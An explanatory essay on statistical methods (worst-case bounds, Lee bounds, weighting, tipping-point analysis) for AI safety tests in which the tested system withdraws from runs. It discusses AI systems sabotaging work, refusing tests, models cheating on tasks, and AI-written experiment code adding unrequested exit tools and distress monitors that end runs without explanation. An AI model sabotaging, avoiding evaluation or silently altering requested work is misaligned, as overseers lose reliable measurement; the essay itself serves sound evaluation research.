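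Because the 20 are a random sample of the 80, their rate of 25% is a fair estimate for the whole group, which suggests misbehaviour in about 20 of the 80. Adding the 6 cases from the finished runs gives

(6 + 20) / 200 = 13%

The estimate is rough. With 5 bad runs in a sample of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the number of bad runs among all 80 is 9 to 36, which puts the overall rate between 7.5% and 21%. Even the low end is above the 5% rate from the finished runs alone.

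This method works mainly because the runs are selected at random. Suppose the tester instead sends a quick reminder in all 80 runs and gets 30 of them to finish, with misbehaviour in 2. This sample is larger and easier to obtain. But if the system dropped its objection easily in those 30 runs and would have misbehaved in 18 of the other 50, the tester would project about 5 bad runs among the 80 instead of 20, and report 5.7% overall. The reminders in the UK AI Security Institute's test had this weakness, since they recovered only the runs in which a model was ready to drop its objection.

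Runs can also drop out of the follow-up. If only 12 of the 20 runs finish, the other 8 represent 32 of the original 80, and the tester still knows nothing about those 32. This is better than knowing nothing about all 80, provided the report states how many are still unknown.

The less obvious assumption is that the second approach doesn't change the behaviour. A trial nurse who rings a former patient to ask about his blood pressure is unlikely to alter it, but a tester who argues with a system until it agrees to a task may have talked it out of its reasons for sabotage, or shown it that someone cares a great deal about the task. The 13% is therefore an estimate of how the system behaves after persuasion. It fits a company well if its staff will push back on refusals in the same way, and less well if they will accept them.

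### Is it acceptable to override a withdrawal?

The National Research Council limits its follow-up sample to people who have not withdrawn their consent. It also wants investigators to address a dissatisfied participant's concerns without letting their efforts ["cross over into coercion"]. An AI tester who repeats a request until the system complies, or who uses a version that can't refuse, recovers data by overriding the withdrawal. Whether that is wrong depends partly on whether AI systems have interests that a refusal protects, a question Cassel and colleagues describe as uncertain and contested.

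One argument for going ahead with a test when a system wants to withdraw is that the test protects other people. A patient in a trial can reasonably decide to stop because he is risking his own health, but if a system is going to do safety research or run other people's computers, most of the risk falls on people who never agreed to it. The FDA also argues that if subjects could choose which of their results counted, the potential for bias would be "immense". A system that could end any inconvenient test would have that power, and a badly behaved system would have the most reason to use it. The FDA also cites international guidelines under which scientifically invalid research is unethical because it exposes subjects to risk for no benefit. The same concern applies to putting an AI system through an unpleasant scenario 200 times and learning nothing.

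Even a modest chance that these systems have experiences makes ignoring their refusals by default a bad habit to build into a process that testers will repeat millions of times. Researchers who study a system's objections also want it to state them openly, and it may stop doing so if its refusals have no effect. Keeping a version that refuses nothing is also dangerous. Bowen and colleagues warn that the files for such models are a prime target for thieves, who would get the model's full abilities with no safeguards.

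The case for some overriding seems stronger, at least for systems that companies are about to trust with serious work, but it doesn't justify every method equally. Asking a system why it left barely overrides anything, because refusing a task isn't the same as refusing to discuss it. Repeating the request once with a fuller explanation is normal between colleagues. Twenty rounds of pressure are harder to defend and produce the least trustworthy data. A random follow-up sample is ethically better in this respect because the tester overrides 20 refusals instead of 80. The tester can also set the number of attempts beforehand and accept the system's answer after the last one.

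The version that has lost the ability to refuse is a less clear case. It never objected, so in one sense the tester overrides nothing. But someone removed its ability to object because the original had objected, and a person who thinks the original's refusals deserve some respect may consider this little better than asking twenty times.

### Exits that nobody planned

Some attrition comes from the people or systems that build the test. AI models now write much of the code for experiments on other models, and Cassel and colleagues found that they sometimes add an exit for the model being studied. In experiments with impossible tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 added an exit in 29% of the versions it wrote, GPT-5.5 in 18% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2%. The users had not asked for an exit or suggested that the experiment might harm anyone. Cassel and colleagues compare these exits to the ability Anthropic has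 given Claude to end a rare subset of conversations.

In one version, Opus 4.8 told the subject to keep working until the tests passed. It also offered the subject a tool for giving up if it became convinced that the task was impossible, with a space for a reason. A designer who expected every run to last until the time limit would find that some ended early. The study examined the code and didn't measure how often subjects would have used the exits.

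Other additions ended the run without the subject asking. Opus 4.8 wrote a monitor for signs of distress in 21% of its versions and GPT-5.5 in 11%, usually to stop the run once distress passed a threshold. One of these monitors stopped a run after at least four turns if the last three messages had each scored 6 or more out of 10 for frustration. The user had asked for the most severe examples of distress, so the program would end runs just as they became useful for that request.

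The lost turns are missing at random in the statistical sense, because the monitor acts only on messages already in the transcript. They would still be hard to estimate, because the monitor stops every run that meets its conditions, leaving no similar runs that continued for comparison. Opus 4.8 wrote the program to keep the transcript and record why the run stopped. A researcher could therefore count how many runs reached the threshold, but couldn't find out how much worse they would have become.

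The problem was much rarer in the experiments closest to ordinary safety testing. When the user wanted to measure cheating on impossible tasks, the five models took protective action of any kind in only 3% of versions on average, compared with 33% in the experiment on emotional instability. But a designer can't count on the model to explain such changes. Across all the experiments, the models gave no reason for 38% of their protective actions in either the code's documentation or their messages to the user. Anyone who runs a test that a model has written should first search the code for exit tools and stopping rules, then decide whether to remove each one or keep it and count how often it ends a run.

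## Calculating the range the missing runs allow

Even after reminders and follow-up, testers usually have some runs with unknown outcomes. They can still calculate the lowest and highest misbehaviour rates that fit what they saw, without assuming anything about the withdrawn runs.

### The lowest and highest possible rates

The overall rate is (1 − *w*)*p* + *wq*, where *w* is the share of runs withdrawn, *p* is the misbehaviour rate in finished runs and *q* is the rate the withdrawn runs would have shown. The testers know *w* and *p*. All they know about *q* is that it lies between 0 and 1, like any rate, so they can put in each extreme:

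lowest rate = (1 − *w*)*p*

highest rate = (1 − *w*)*p* + *w*

In the invented test, the lowest rate is 6 out of 200, or 3%, and the highest is 86 out of 200, or 43%. The gap between them always equals *w*, here 40 percentage points.

The economist Charles Manski published this analysis in 1989 and repeats it in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026). Without more information, no range narrower than the worst-case range can be justified. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) proves this for outcomes on a scale with a fixed number of points, where the width of the range is the share of runs missing times the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores. If a grader scores severity from 1 to 5 and 40% of runs are missing, the range for the average score is 1.6 points wide. The method fails for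 an outcome with no maximum, such as the amount of money a system might steal, because a single missing run could be arbitrarily bad.

Testers use the range to estimate how often the system would misbehave if it finished every run. Its top end therefore measures something different from the composite outcome, although both are 43%.

*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* treats refusals as missing completely at random. A tester who does the same replaces this range with a single figure, 5%. Manski calls firm conclusions that rest on unsupported assumptions "incredible certitude".

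### Why more runs don't narrow the range

A test result is uncertain partly because the testers saw only a sample of what the system might do. If they repeated the invented test, they might find 4 or 9 bad runs instead of 6. Using a 95% confidence interval at each end to allow for this sampling error widens the range from 3–43% to about 1–50%.

With 2,000 runs and the same proportions, the stretched range would be about 2% to 45%. With unlimited runs, it would narrow only to 3% to 43%, because the share of withdrawals would stay the same. Economists call this remaining uncertainty, which no increase in sample size can remove, an identification problem.

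Election polls are an extreme example. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) describes May 2024 polling in which 54.4% of respondents preferred Donald Trump, but the response rate was below 1.4%. Without assumptions about the people who didn't respond, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Pollsters usually report a margin of error of a few points, which covers only sampling error.

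### When the testers find no misbehaviour

Many safety tests find no misbehaviour, as the UK AI Security Institute's sabotage tests did. Surgeons who report a series of operations without a death also have to estimate a risk from zero events. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a formula known as the rule of three. If nothing goes wrong in *n* cases, the upper 95% limit on the risk is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is more than 30.

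To see where the 3 comes from, suppose the system misbehaves at a true rate *r* and the runs are independent. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The upper limit is the value of *r* at which this chance is 5%, since at any higher rate a clean record is even less likely. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *r* is small, ln(1 − *r*) is roughly −*r*, so *r* is roughly 3/*n*.

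If the invented test had found no misbehaviour in its 120 finished runs, the upper limit would be 2.5%, compared with 1.5% for 200 finished runs. A tester who reports "no misbehaviour in 200 runs" and quotes the 1.5% has counted the 80 withdrawals as clean. Without assumptions about the withdrawn runs, the rate could be anywhere from 0% to 40% before sampling error, which raises the upper limit to about 46%.

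Testers can use the same arithmetic to work out how many withdrawals they can allow. Suppose they want to claim that a system would misbehave in fewer than 5% of runs, and they make no assumption about the missing ones. If they start 200 runs and find no misbehaviour, they can make the claim at 95% confidence only if the system withdraws from 4 runs or fewer.

Results with no failures are also easy to misuse in comparisons. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that applying the rule of three to some options and other methods to the rest can produce incoherent assessments. For example, a model with no failures in 100 runs gets an upper limit of 3%, while a model with one failure in 100 gets an ordinary estimate of 1%, so comparing the two numbers directly would make the model that failed look safer.

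Even a true rate well below 1.5% may matter once a system is in wide use. At 1.5%, a company that gives a system 10,000 tasks a month would see 150 cases of misbehaviour. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) finds that harmful outputs are often rare for a supposedly safe model but would still occur at the scale of real use. It estimates their rate using a deliberately unsafe version of the model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also looks for ways to measure behaviour too rare for ordinary testing. Both papers address samples with too few bad events, which is a different problem from runs that end before anyone can see what the system would do.

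### Comparing two models

Suppose the testers run the same 200 scenarios on a rival model. The rival withdraws from only 20 and misbehaves in 18 of the 180 it finishes.

| | Original model | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Runs started | 200 | 200 |
| Withdrawn | 80 | 20 |
| Misbehaviour in finished runs | 6 of 120 | 18 of 180 |
| Completers-only rate | 5% | 10% |
| Worst-case range | 3% to 43% | 9% to 19% |

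The original model misbehaves half as often as the rival in finished runs. But the ranges overlap, so the testers can't say which model would misbehave more often if both finished every run. The original's rate could be anywhere from 16 percentage points lower than the rival's to 34 points higher. The width of that interval, 50 points, is the sum of the two withdrawal rates.

If the original model had withdrawn from 11 runs or fewer and still misbehaved in 6, it would have at most 17 bad runs, one fewer than the rival's known total. The ranking of the two models would then be clear, leaving sampling error aside.

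A developer can't improve the top of the range by training a model to avoid the test, which makes that figure useful when developers compete on safety scores. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse a scenario in which it used to misbehave. The completers-only rate falls, but the top of the range stays the same, because it counts refused runs as bad. If the model also starts refusing scenarios that it used to complete honestly, the top of the range rises.

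### Comparing two framings of a task

Testers can often get a narrower range when they compare two versions of a test and assign runs to them at random. The method comes from the Princeton economist David Lee, who wanted to know whether Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people, raised wages. Applicants were randomly assigned to the programme or a control group, but researchers can see wages only for people who have jobs, and the programme affected who had one.

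An AI safety test might compare two ways of describing a task, with 100 runs of each. With framing A, the system finishes 90 runs and misbehaves in 9 of them (10%). With framing B, it finishes 60 and misbehaves in 3 of them (5%). The rate is twice as high under A, but A's finished runs include some that the system would have refused under B, and those may be the risky ones.

Lee's approach is to compare the framings only on runs that the system would finish under either one. These runs form one of the principal strata. The approach assumes monotonicity, meaning that the change of framing affects withdrawal in only one direction. Here, that means the system would finish every run under A that it would finish under B.

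If so, all 60 finished runs under B belong to the group that would finish either way, and the misbehaviour rate in that group under B is 5%. Because the assignment was random, the 90 finished runs under A should include about 60 of the same kind. The other 30 finished only because of the framing. Nobody can tell which 30 they are, so the tester considers both extremes:

- If the extra 30 include all 9 bad runs, the remaining 60 include none, and the rate under A is 0%.
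- If the extra 30 include no bad runs, the remaining 60 include all 9, and the rate under A is 15%.

In runs that would finish under both framings, A's rate lies between 0% and 15%, against 5% for B. Framing A could therefore change misbehaviour by anything from a 5-point drop to a 10-point rise. The worst-case comparison over all 200 runs gives a much wider range, from 34 points better than B to 16 points worse. But Lee's narrower range leaves out every run that the system would refuse under B.

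Trimming gave a much narrower range in the original study, *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008). The worst-case range for the effect on wages after four years ran from −75% to +80%, but with trimming, Lee could reject effects below −3.7% or above 11.2%. At week 90, the estimated range was only 4.2% to 4.3%, even though wages were missing for about 54% of people. The range can be that narrow because, under monotonicity, the amount of trimming depends on the difference between the two groups' shares of missing data, so nothing is trimmed if both groups lose the same share.

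### When monotonicity fails

That last result is dangerous if monotonicity is false. The system may refuse different work under each framing, and if the total numbers of refusals happen to match, the method trims nothing even though the remaining runs cover different work.

Monotonicity fails whenever a framing makes the system more willing to do some tasks and less willing to do others. For example, telling a system that its work is for safety research might make it more willing to measure cheating but less willing to train a model to hide its feelings. Lee gives a similar example from Job Corps, where counselling might help some people find work and persuade others to go back to school.

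Small violations of monotonicity can also make the range wrong. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) constructs an example in which monotonicity is roughly true and the treatment has no effect on the people whose outcomes are always observed. Lee's method gives a range of 0.02 to 1.46 for that effect, which excludes the correct answer of zero.

Lee says the assumption can't be tested in a study that records only each person's treatment, whether the outcome was observed and, if so, what it was. AI testers can partly test it by running every scenario several times under both framings. If the system reliably finishes some scenarios under B but refuses them under A, the assumption is false.

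Testers who doubt the assumption can drop it and accept a wider range. Lee describes Zhang and Rubin's method for doing this. It works only if the two completion rates add up to more than 100%, because otherwise there might be no runs that would finish under both framings. Here the rates are 90% for framing A and 60% for framing B. A loses 10 runs in 100, so at most 10 of the 60 runs that finish under B would have failed to finish under A, which leaves at least 50 that would finish under both. In this group, A's rate is between 0% and 18% (9 out of 50) and B's is between 0% and 6% (3 out of 50).

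Good records can narrow Lee's range. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) explains that researchers can do the trimming separately within groups they have recorded, such as topics. Suppose the runs in the example were split equally between two topics:

| | Finished under A | Bad under A | Finished under B | Bad under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 45 of 50 | 9 | 45 of 50 | 3 |
| Changing values | 45 of 50 | 0 | 15 of 50 | 0 |

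The framings lose equal numbers of runs on monitoring, so no runs need trimming there, and the runs on changing values contain no misbehaviour to trim. If monotonicity holds within each topic, the misbehaviour rate under A among runs that would finish under either framing is 9 out of 60, or exactly 15%, compared with 5% under B. The totals are the same as before, but knowing the topics leaves sampling error as the only uncertainty.

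### Are these ranges too wide to use?

A manager who asks how often a system misbehaves may get little use from an answer of "between 3% and 43%". The statistician William Cochran helped propose a worst-case treatment of missing survey answers in the 1950s, but later decided that the resulting ranges were too wide to be useful. According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), worst-case ranges for the effect of a treatment are often uninteresting in practice because they include zero.

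The complaint is fair if the tester ignores something they know about the missing runs. Dominitz and Manski call decision makers "nihilist" if they disregard credible information, but they don't think it nihilistic to assume nothing when researchers have little understanding of why the data are missing. Testers are roughly in that position with AI refusals, so they would need an assumption they couldn't defend to get a narrower range. Manski calls the general trade-off the "Law of Decreasing Credibility", under which stronger assumptions make conclusions less believable.

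A wide range can still settle some decisions. If a company won't deploy a system that would misbehave in more than 5% of runs, the rival model fails, ignoring sampling error, because its rate is at least 9% whatever the withdrawn runs would have shown. Many ranges are also narrow. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the medical questions in *HealMed*, so the range for its overall accuracy is less than half a percentage point wide.

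When the range is too wide for the decision, the most convincing way to narrow it is to follow up a random sample of the withdrawn runs, even if some of those don't finish either. If 12 of 20 sampled runs finish and 3 of those 12 are bad, scaling up to all 80 withdrawn runs gives about 12 bad runs among 48, with the other 32 still unknown. The range becomes 9% to 25%, less than half as wide as before, though the sampling error is large because only 12 sampled runs finished.

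Testers can also narrow the range by using their records of how each run ended. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016), a study of HIV in Malawi, gets narrower ranges by distinguishing types of missing data and assuming that only some are missing at random. Researchers can then change which types the assumption covers, one at a time, and see how the result changes. In the invented test, a tester might have good reason to think that the 12 early exits would have gone like the finished runs, which would shrink the range to between 3.3% and 37.3%. Assuming the same of the 8 partly finished tasks would shrink it further, to between 3.5% and 33.5%. Most of the remaining width comes from the 46 open refusals, for which this assumption is hardest to justify.

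Combining results from groups that should have the same underlying rate can narrow the range further. Manski imagines three doctors whose patients have the same chance of survival. Because of missing data, the ranges for that chance are 40% to 70%, 20% to 60% and 50% to 100%. The true chance must be between 50% and 60%, because only those values lie in all three ranges.

Two wordings of a request could serve the same purpose as the doctors. The range is 3% to 43% under the original wording, and 8% to 28% under the gentler wording in the earlier example, which had 16 bad runs among 160 finished. If the wording affects only whether the system withdraws, and not how it would behave if it continued, the rate must lie between 8% and 28%, before allowing for sampling error. That rules out the completers-only figure of 5%. The assumption is a strong one, since Claude Opus 4.8 wrote different code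 for the same experiment depending on the user's stated motive. It would be false if the two ranges didn't overlap and sampling error couldn't explain the gap, but an overlap doesn't show that it is true.

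## Adjusting for withdrawals and testing the assumptions

The worst-case range for the invented test is wide, from 3% to 43%, because it is calculated without assuming anything about the withdrawn runs. Testers have to make some assumption about those runs to get a narrower range. Medical statisticians usually begin with an assumption that makes good use of the trial's records, then make it less favourable until the conclusion changes.

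### Weighting by type of work

Suppose half of the 200 runs were safety research and half were general research.

| | Started | Withdrawn | Finished | Misbehaviour in finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 100 | 70 | 30 | 5 (16.7%) |
| General research | 100 | 10 | 90 | 1 (1.1%) |
| Total | 200 | 80 | 120 | 6 (5%) |

The system withdrew mostly from the riskier work, so general research makes up three-quarters of the finished runs but only half of those the testers started. This lowers the rate calculated from finished runs alone.

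Weighting the finished runs restores the original mix of safety-research and general runs. The system finished 30 of the 100 safety-research runs, so each of those counts as 3.33 runs (100/30). It finished 90 of the 100 general runs, so each of those counts as 1.11 (100/90). The 5 bad safety-research runs then count as 16.7 and the one bad general run as 1.1, for a total of 17.8 bad runs out of 200, or 8.9%. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting, because each weight is one divided by the chance that a run of that type finishes.

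The 8.9% is a fair estimate if the outcomes are missing at random given the type of work, meaning that the withdrawn safety-research runs would have gone bad as often as the finished ones, and likewise for general research. This assumption is easier to believe than the one behind the 5%, which treats a refused safety task as an average task.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise because it now depends heavily on 30 runs. One more bad run among them would raise the estimate to 10.6%, and one fewer would lower it to 7.2%.

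Weighting also helps only if the testers recorded features related to withdrawal. If they had split the runs by an unrelated feature, such as whether the scenario mentioned a deadline, the weights would all have been equal and the answer would still have been 5%. So an estimate that doesn't change after weighting is not much reassurance. *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models know their own limits, is an example, although its gaps came from unreadable answers and failed calls to the provider, not from refusals. Its main result was that a failure rate fell by 72.9% between two conditions, and weighting did not change that figure. Counting missing answers as wrong cut it to 55.5%, and allowing the gaps to depend moderately on the unseen answers gave a range from 12.3% to 77.8%.

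Testers with more detailed records can replace the two groups with two statistical models, one predicting whether a run finishes and the other whether it goes bad. A "doubly robust" estimator combines them. It predicts an outcome for every run the testers started, then corrects the average using the weighted errors of those predictions on the finished runs. In a large enough sample, the estimate is right if either model is right. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (Zeng, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) studies this estimator for conversations that users didn't rate. Both models still assume that outcomes are missing at random, so the estimate can be wrong if they aren't, despite the estimator's name.

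Zeng and colleagues focus mainly on another problem, that responses from the same source resemble each other. A tester learns less from ten runs of one scenario than from one run each of ten scenarios. *GYROval*, the cultural-values benchmark, ran each question 30 times on most of its models, at a setting that makes answers nearly repeatable. Each model gave between 6,338 and 11,200 responses, but these carried only as much information as 214 to 296 independent ones. If the 200 runs in the invented test came from 20 scenarios, the uncertainty around 8.9% could be much larger than it would be for 200 independent runs.

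### When the system withdraws from every run

Weighting requires some finished runs of every type. As part of their assumption, Zeng and colleagues require every case to have some chance of producing an outcome. If the system finishes none of 20 runs of one type, the weight is 20 divided by zero, and there is no finished run to apply it to.

Suppose 20 of the 100 safety-research runs asked the system to train a model to hide its feelings, and it refused them all. All 30 finished safety-research runs are then among the other 80. A tester who weights safety research as a single group still gets 8.9%, and the calculation doesn't show that 20 of the runs had no counterpart among the finished ones. It is more honest to weight only the other 180 runs, which gives an estimated 14.4 bad runs, and to treat the results of these 20 as unknown. The overall rate is then between 7.2% and 17.2%, depending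 on how many of the 20 would have been bad.

A group with very few finished runs is nearly as bad. In the second dataset of their study of biased treatment by nationality, Kashif and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 refused 58 of 60 prompts about North Koreans. Weighting would make each of the two remaining responses stand for 30 prompts.

Researchers often drop such items instead. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which compares the values of language models with those of Europeans, left out of its main analysis any survey question that at least one model refused completely. These included the two questions that people were least willing to answer, one about their left-right political position and the other about whether women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) removed two of its 20 dilemmas, both about veterinary care,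 from its main comparison because some providers refused them. Dropping items is reasonable if researchers report that their result covers only the remaining ones. METR similarly lost some of its most informative long tasks when it discarded the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated.

### Letting the withdrawn runs be worse

Even within safety research, the system may refuse the tasks it objects to most, and those may be the ones it would have sabotaged. If so, the outcomes are missing not at random, and weighting underestimates the sabotage rate. Testers can't measure the size of this error from the finished runs, but they can represent it with a single number and vary that number to see how the estimate changes.

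Let *k* be how many times more often withdrawn runs would go bad than finished runs of the same type. The expected number of bad runs among the withdrawn ones is

70 × (5/30) × *k* + 10 × (1/90) × *k* = 11.78*k*

Adding the 6 known cases gives

overall rate = (6 + 11.78*k*) / 200

| *k* | Bad runs among the 80 withdrawn | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3% |
| 1 | 11.8 | 8.9% |
| 2 | 23.6 | 14.8% |
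| 3 | 35.3 | 20.7% |

Setting *k* = 0 assumes that the system would have behaved perfectly in every run it left. Setting *k* = 1 gives the weighted estimate. The table omits the probability of each *k* because the test provides no evidence about it.

Now suppose a company will deploy the system only if it would misbehave in no more than 10% of runs. That allows 20 bad runs. The testers already know about 6, so the system passes if the withdrawn runs would have contained no more than 14. The tipping point, the value of *k* at which the conclusion changes, is 14 divided by 11.78, or about 1.19. The system would therefore fail if the withdrawn runs were only about a fifth riskier than finished runs of the same type.

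If the testers had ignored the type of work, the tipping point would have looked much safer. Applying the overall 5% rate to the 80 withdrawn runs gives 4*k* bad runs and a tipping point of 3.5. Both calculations allow 14 bad runs among the 80, or 17.5%, but the pooled version compares that rate with 5%, the average for all finished runs. However, 70 of the 80 withdrawn runs were safety research, where 16.7% of finished runs went bad. Even if withdrawal had nothing to do with hidden risk, the withdrawn runs would have gone bad about 2.9 times as often as the average finished run. Most of the apparent margin therefore comes from the difference between the two types of work, which the testers had on record.

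Developers who report a tipping point should also report the groups they used to calculate it, because a developer who wants a reassuring number can get one by using no groups at all.

These figures also ignore sampling error. If the company wants the upper 95% confidence limit, not just the estimate, to stay below 10%, the tipping point falls to roughly 0.5. Testers would then have to argue that withdrawn runs are only half as risky as finished ones. This might be true of a system that objects openly instead of sabotaging work in secret, but testers would need evidence for it.

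### How large could *k* be?

In drug trials, researchers call a result robust if doctors find the tipping point too extreme to be plausible. Doctors can draw on experience of what happens to patients who stop taking a drug. AI testers have very little comparable experience, but they have a few ways to judge whether a tipping point of 1.19 is plausible.

Following up a random sample is the best of these because it estimates *k* directly. The follow-up in the earlier example implied about 20 bad runs among the 80 withdrawn, which gives a *k* of 1.7, well past the tipping point. The confidence interval of 9 to 36 bad runs corresponds to a *k* between about 0.8 and 3.1, so the follow-up makes the 10% claim doubtful but doesn't quite refute it.

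Without a follow-up, testers can still estimate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn a result. Zeng and colleagues point to a method that measures how closely an unrecorded factor would need to be linked to both the gaps and the outcomes, and compares it with factors the researchers did record. Testers can also apply the idea to simple counts. Suppose half of the 100 safety-research tasks provoke a strong objection that the testers can't see. The system withdraws from 40 of those 50 tasks and from 30 of the other 50. It would misbehave in 26% of the tasks that provoke the objection and 12% of the rest. These numbers fit the 5 bad runs in the 30 finished ones, and they imply 14 bad runs among the 70 withdrawn, enough to push the overall rate just past 10%.

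So the hidden objection has to raise the withdrawal rate from 60% to 80% and roughly double the rate of misbehaviour. Safety research had seven times as many withdrawals as general research and a misbehaviour rate 15 times as high. In the testers' position, we wouldn't rely on the 10% claim, because a much weaker factor than one they already know about would be enough to undermine it.

The multiplier *k* can't exceed 6 in safety research, because at 6 every withdrawn run goes bad. In general research, where one finished run in 90 was bad, even *k* = 3 means a rate of only 3.3%, so the 10 withdrawn general runs count as nearly harmless in every row of the table. To allow for this, testers can give each type of work its own *k*. They can also multiply the odds instead of the rate, which keeps every result below 100%. *Estimands and their Estimators for Clinical Trials Impacted by the COVID-19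 Pandemic* (2022) describes the odds version for yes-or-no outcomes. In the invented test, the odds version puts the tipping point at 1.23, so the choice between odds and rate hardly matters here.

### Imputation, pattern-mixture models and selection models

Statisticians have more elaborate tools for the same job. Each of them needs an assumption that the finished runs can't confirm.

Imputation fills in missing outcomes. Survey researchers tend to use it when someone skips a question and weighting when someone doesn't respond at all, according to *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026). By that convention, imputation suits a finished run in which the grader failed to score one of several behaviours, and weighting suits a run that the system refused at the start.

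Multiple imputation fills in each missing outcome many times with random draws, because filling it in only once would treat a guess as an observation and make the result look too certain. For each withdrawn safety-research run, the computer might draw "bad" with a probability of about one in six, first varying that probability because 30 runs give only a rough estimate of it. It then calculates the overall rate and repeats the whole process perhaps 100 times. The average comes out near 8.9%, and the spread between the repetitions adds to the reported uncertainty. In its standard form, the method assumes that outcomes are missing at random. It is most useful when the records are detailed, showing for example how far the run had got and what the system said about the task.

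Pattern-mixture models describe finished and withdrawn cases separately and specify how the withdrawn cases differ from the finished ones. The calculation with *k* is a simple pattern-mixture model. In trials, researchers often impute the missing outcomes as if they were missing at random, then shift them by a fixed amount, usually written as delta. *Remiod* (2022), which applies this method to health outcomes recorded in categories, notes that delta can't be estimated from the observed data. Researchers therefore repeat the analysis with larger and larger values of delta until the treatment effect is no longer statistically significant.

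In this approach, the shift can differ between patterns of missing data. The report on trials disrupted by the pandemic suggests treating ordinary loss to follow-up as missing at random while shifting the outcomes of patients who stopped treatment for a reason that matters. Someone testing an AI system could similarly set *k* to 1 for runs the system quit because the task was long, and vary it only for open refusals.

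Selection models instead describe how outcomes arise across all runs, then how the outcome affects whether anyone sees it. The economist James Heckman developed the best-known version in the 1970s for problems like the missing wages in the Job Corps study. His model has one equation for whether the outcome is observed and another for its size, and it estimates how closely the unmeasured influences on the two are correlated. The model uses the data to estimate what the *k* table has to assume, but the estimate also depends on the shape of the distribution that the researcher has chosen for the unmeasured influences, usually a bell curve. The estimate is more trustworthy if some variable affects whether the outcome is observed but has no direct effect on the outcome.

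A change of wording might do that in an AI test. In the earlier example of two wordings, the misbehaviour rate was 5% in the 120 runs that finished under the original and 25% in the 40 more that finished under the gentler one, assuming that the wording affected only withdrawal. The last 40 of the 200 runs finished under neither wording, so their rate is unknown. If they are as risky as the 40 before them, they add 10 bad runs and the overall rate is 13%. If the risk keeps rising in a straight line, their rate is 35%, they add 14 bad runs, and the overall rate is 15%. A selection model extrapolates in the same way with a more sophisticated curve, but the part of the curve that matters most is still beyond the data.

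The statisticians Peter Diggle and Michael Kenward published a version in 1994 for patients measured at repeated visits. In their model, a patient's chance of dropping out at each visit depends on earlier measurements and on the one researchers would have taken that day. This would suit a test that scores a system's frustration at every turn, if the system leaves on the turn when its frustration jumps. Researchers would infer the unrecorded jump partly from a shortage of high scores among the runs that continue. But the distribution of scores may be lopsided, with few high values even when no runs are missing, and researchers can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

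Similar corrections sometimes make a large difference. In *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data*, Lafférs (2026) adjusted an American election survey of about 3,000 people for the possibility that people's willingness to respond depends on what their answer would be. The correction was substantial for a few questions about attitudes and negligible for most. It was large for life satisfaction, but Lafférs presents that result as an illustration of sensitivity, not as a new estimate.

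For most safety tests, the table of *k* seems better than a selection model. It requires only the counts in each group, and a reader who disagrees with the tester's choice of *k* can look at another row. A selection model produces one number, and only a specialist can tell how much of that number came from the assumed curve.

### Long runs that end early

During a long test run, a system may have many opportunities to misbehave before it exits, and discarding the run would waste what the testers saw. Suppose the testers start 100 long runs and the system misbehaves early in 6 of them. It then exits from 40 others and misbehaves later in 9 of the remaining 54.

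One approach treats the exits as censoring, which means that researchers stop observing a case before they know how it ends. In 94% of runs, the system got through the early part without misbehaving. Of the 54 runs that continued, 45, or 83.3%, ended without misbehaviour. Multiplying the two rates gives a 78.3% chance of a run without misbehaviour, so the misbehaviour rate is 21.7%. This assumes that the system would have misbehaved in one in six of the 40 exited runs, the same rate as in the 54 that continued. That adds 6.7 runs to the 15 in which the testers saw misbehaviour.

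The other approach treats an exit as a competing event, meaning one that prevents the outcome from happening. In a study of deaths from cancer, a patient who dies of a heart attack can no longer die of cancer, so it makes little sense to ask when he would have. On this view, the system misbehaved in 15 of 100 runs, so the rate is 15%.

The 15% competing-event rate is how often the system misbehaves if users accept its exits, and calculating it requires no assumption about what would have happened afterwards. The 21.7% censoring estimate is how often the system would misbehave if it couldn't exit, or if someone always restarted the work. The competing-event rate can mislead a company that compares two systems, because a system can lower it by exiting more often. If the system had exited from 58 runs and misbehaved in 6 of the remaining 36, the competing-event rate would fall to 12%, while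 the censoring estimate would still be 21.7%.

The censoring estimate holds only if exits are unrelated to what the system was about to do. A system that leaves just as an opportunity for sabotage comes up would violate this condition. Testers can apply a multiplier *k* here too, which gives 15 + 6.7*k* bad runs in 100. For a limit of 25%, the tipping point is *k* = 1.5.

*Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2025) reports that drug regulators increasingly ask for this sort of check when they suspect that patients left for reasons linked to the outcome. It recommends first using all the data recorded at the start to compare the patients who left with those who stayed. For an AI test, that would mean checking whether the 40 exited runs had different topics, tools or instructions from the 54 that continued.

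### What current AI benchmarks do

Most AI benchmarks apply a fixed rule to refusals and don't model them. Sometimes the choice makes little difference because few responses are missing. *GYROval* excludes refusals and unreadable answers, which made up 2,658 of its 148,500 English responses (1.8%), including only 51 explicit refusals. Filling the gaps with the most common answer to the same question changed its measure of how consistently the models ranked, which runs from 0 to 1, by at most 0.0051.

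That check is less thorough than it looks, because it filled 1,518 gaps but left 1,140 unfilled. The number left matches the 38 cases in which a model gave no usable answer to a question in any of its 30 attempts (38 × 30 = 1,140). So the method seems to have skipped exactly the questions from which a model withdrew completely, where there was no common answer to copy.

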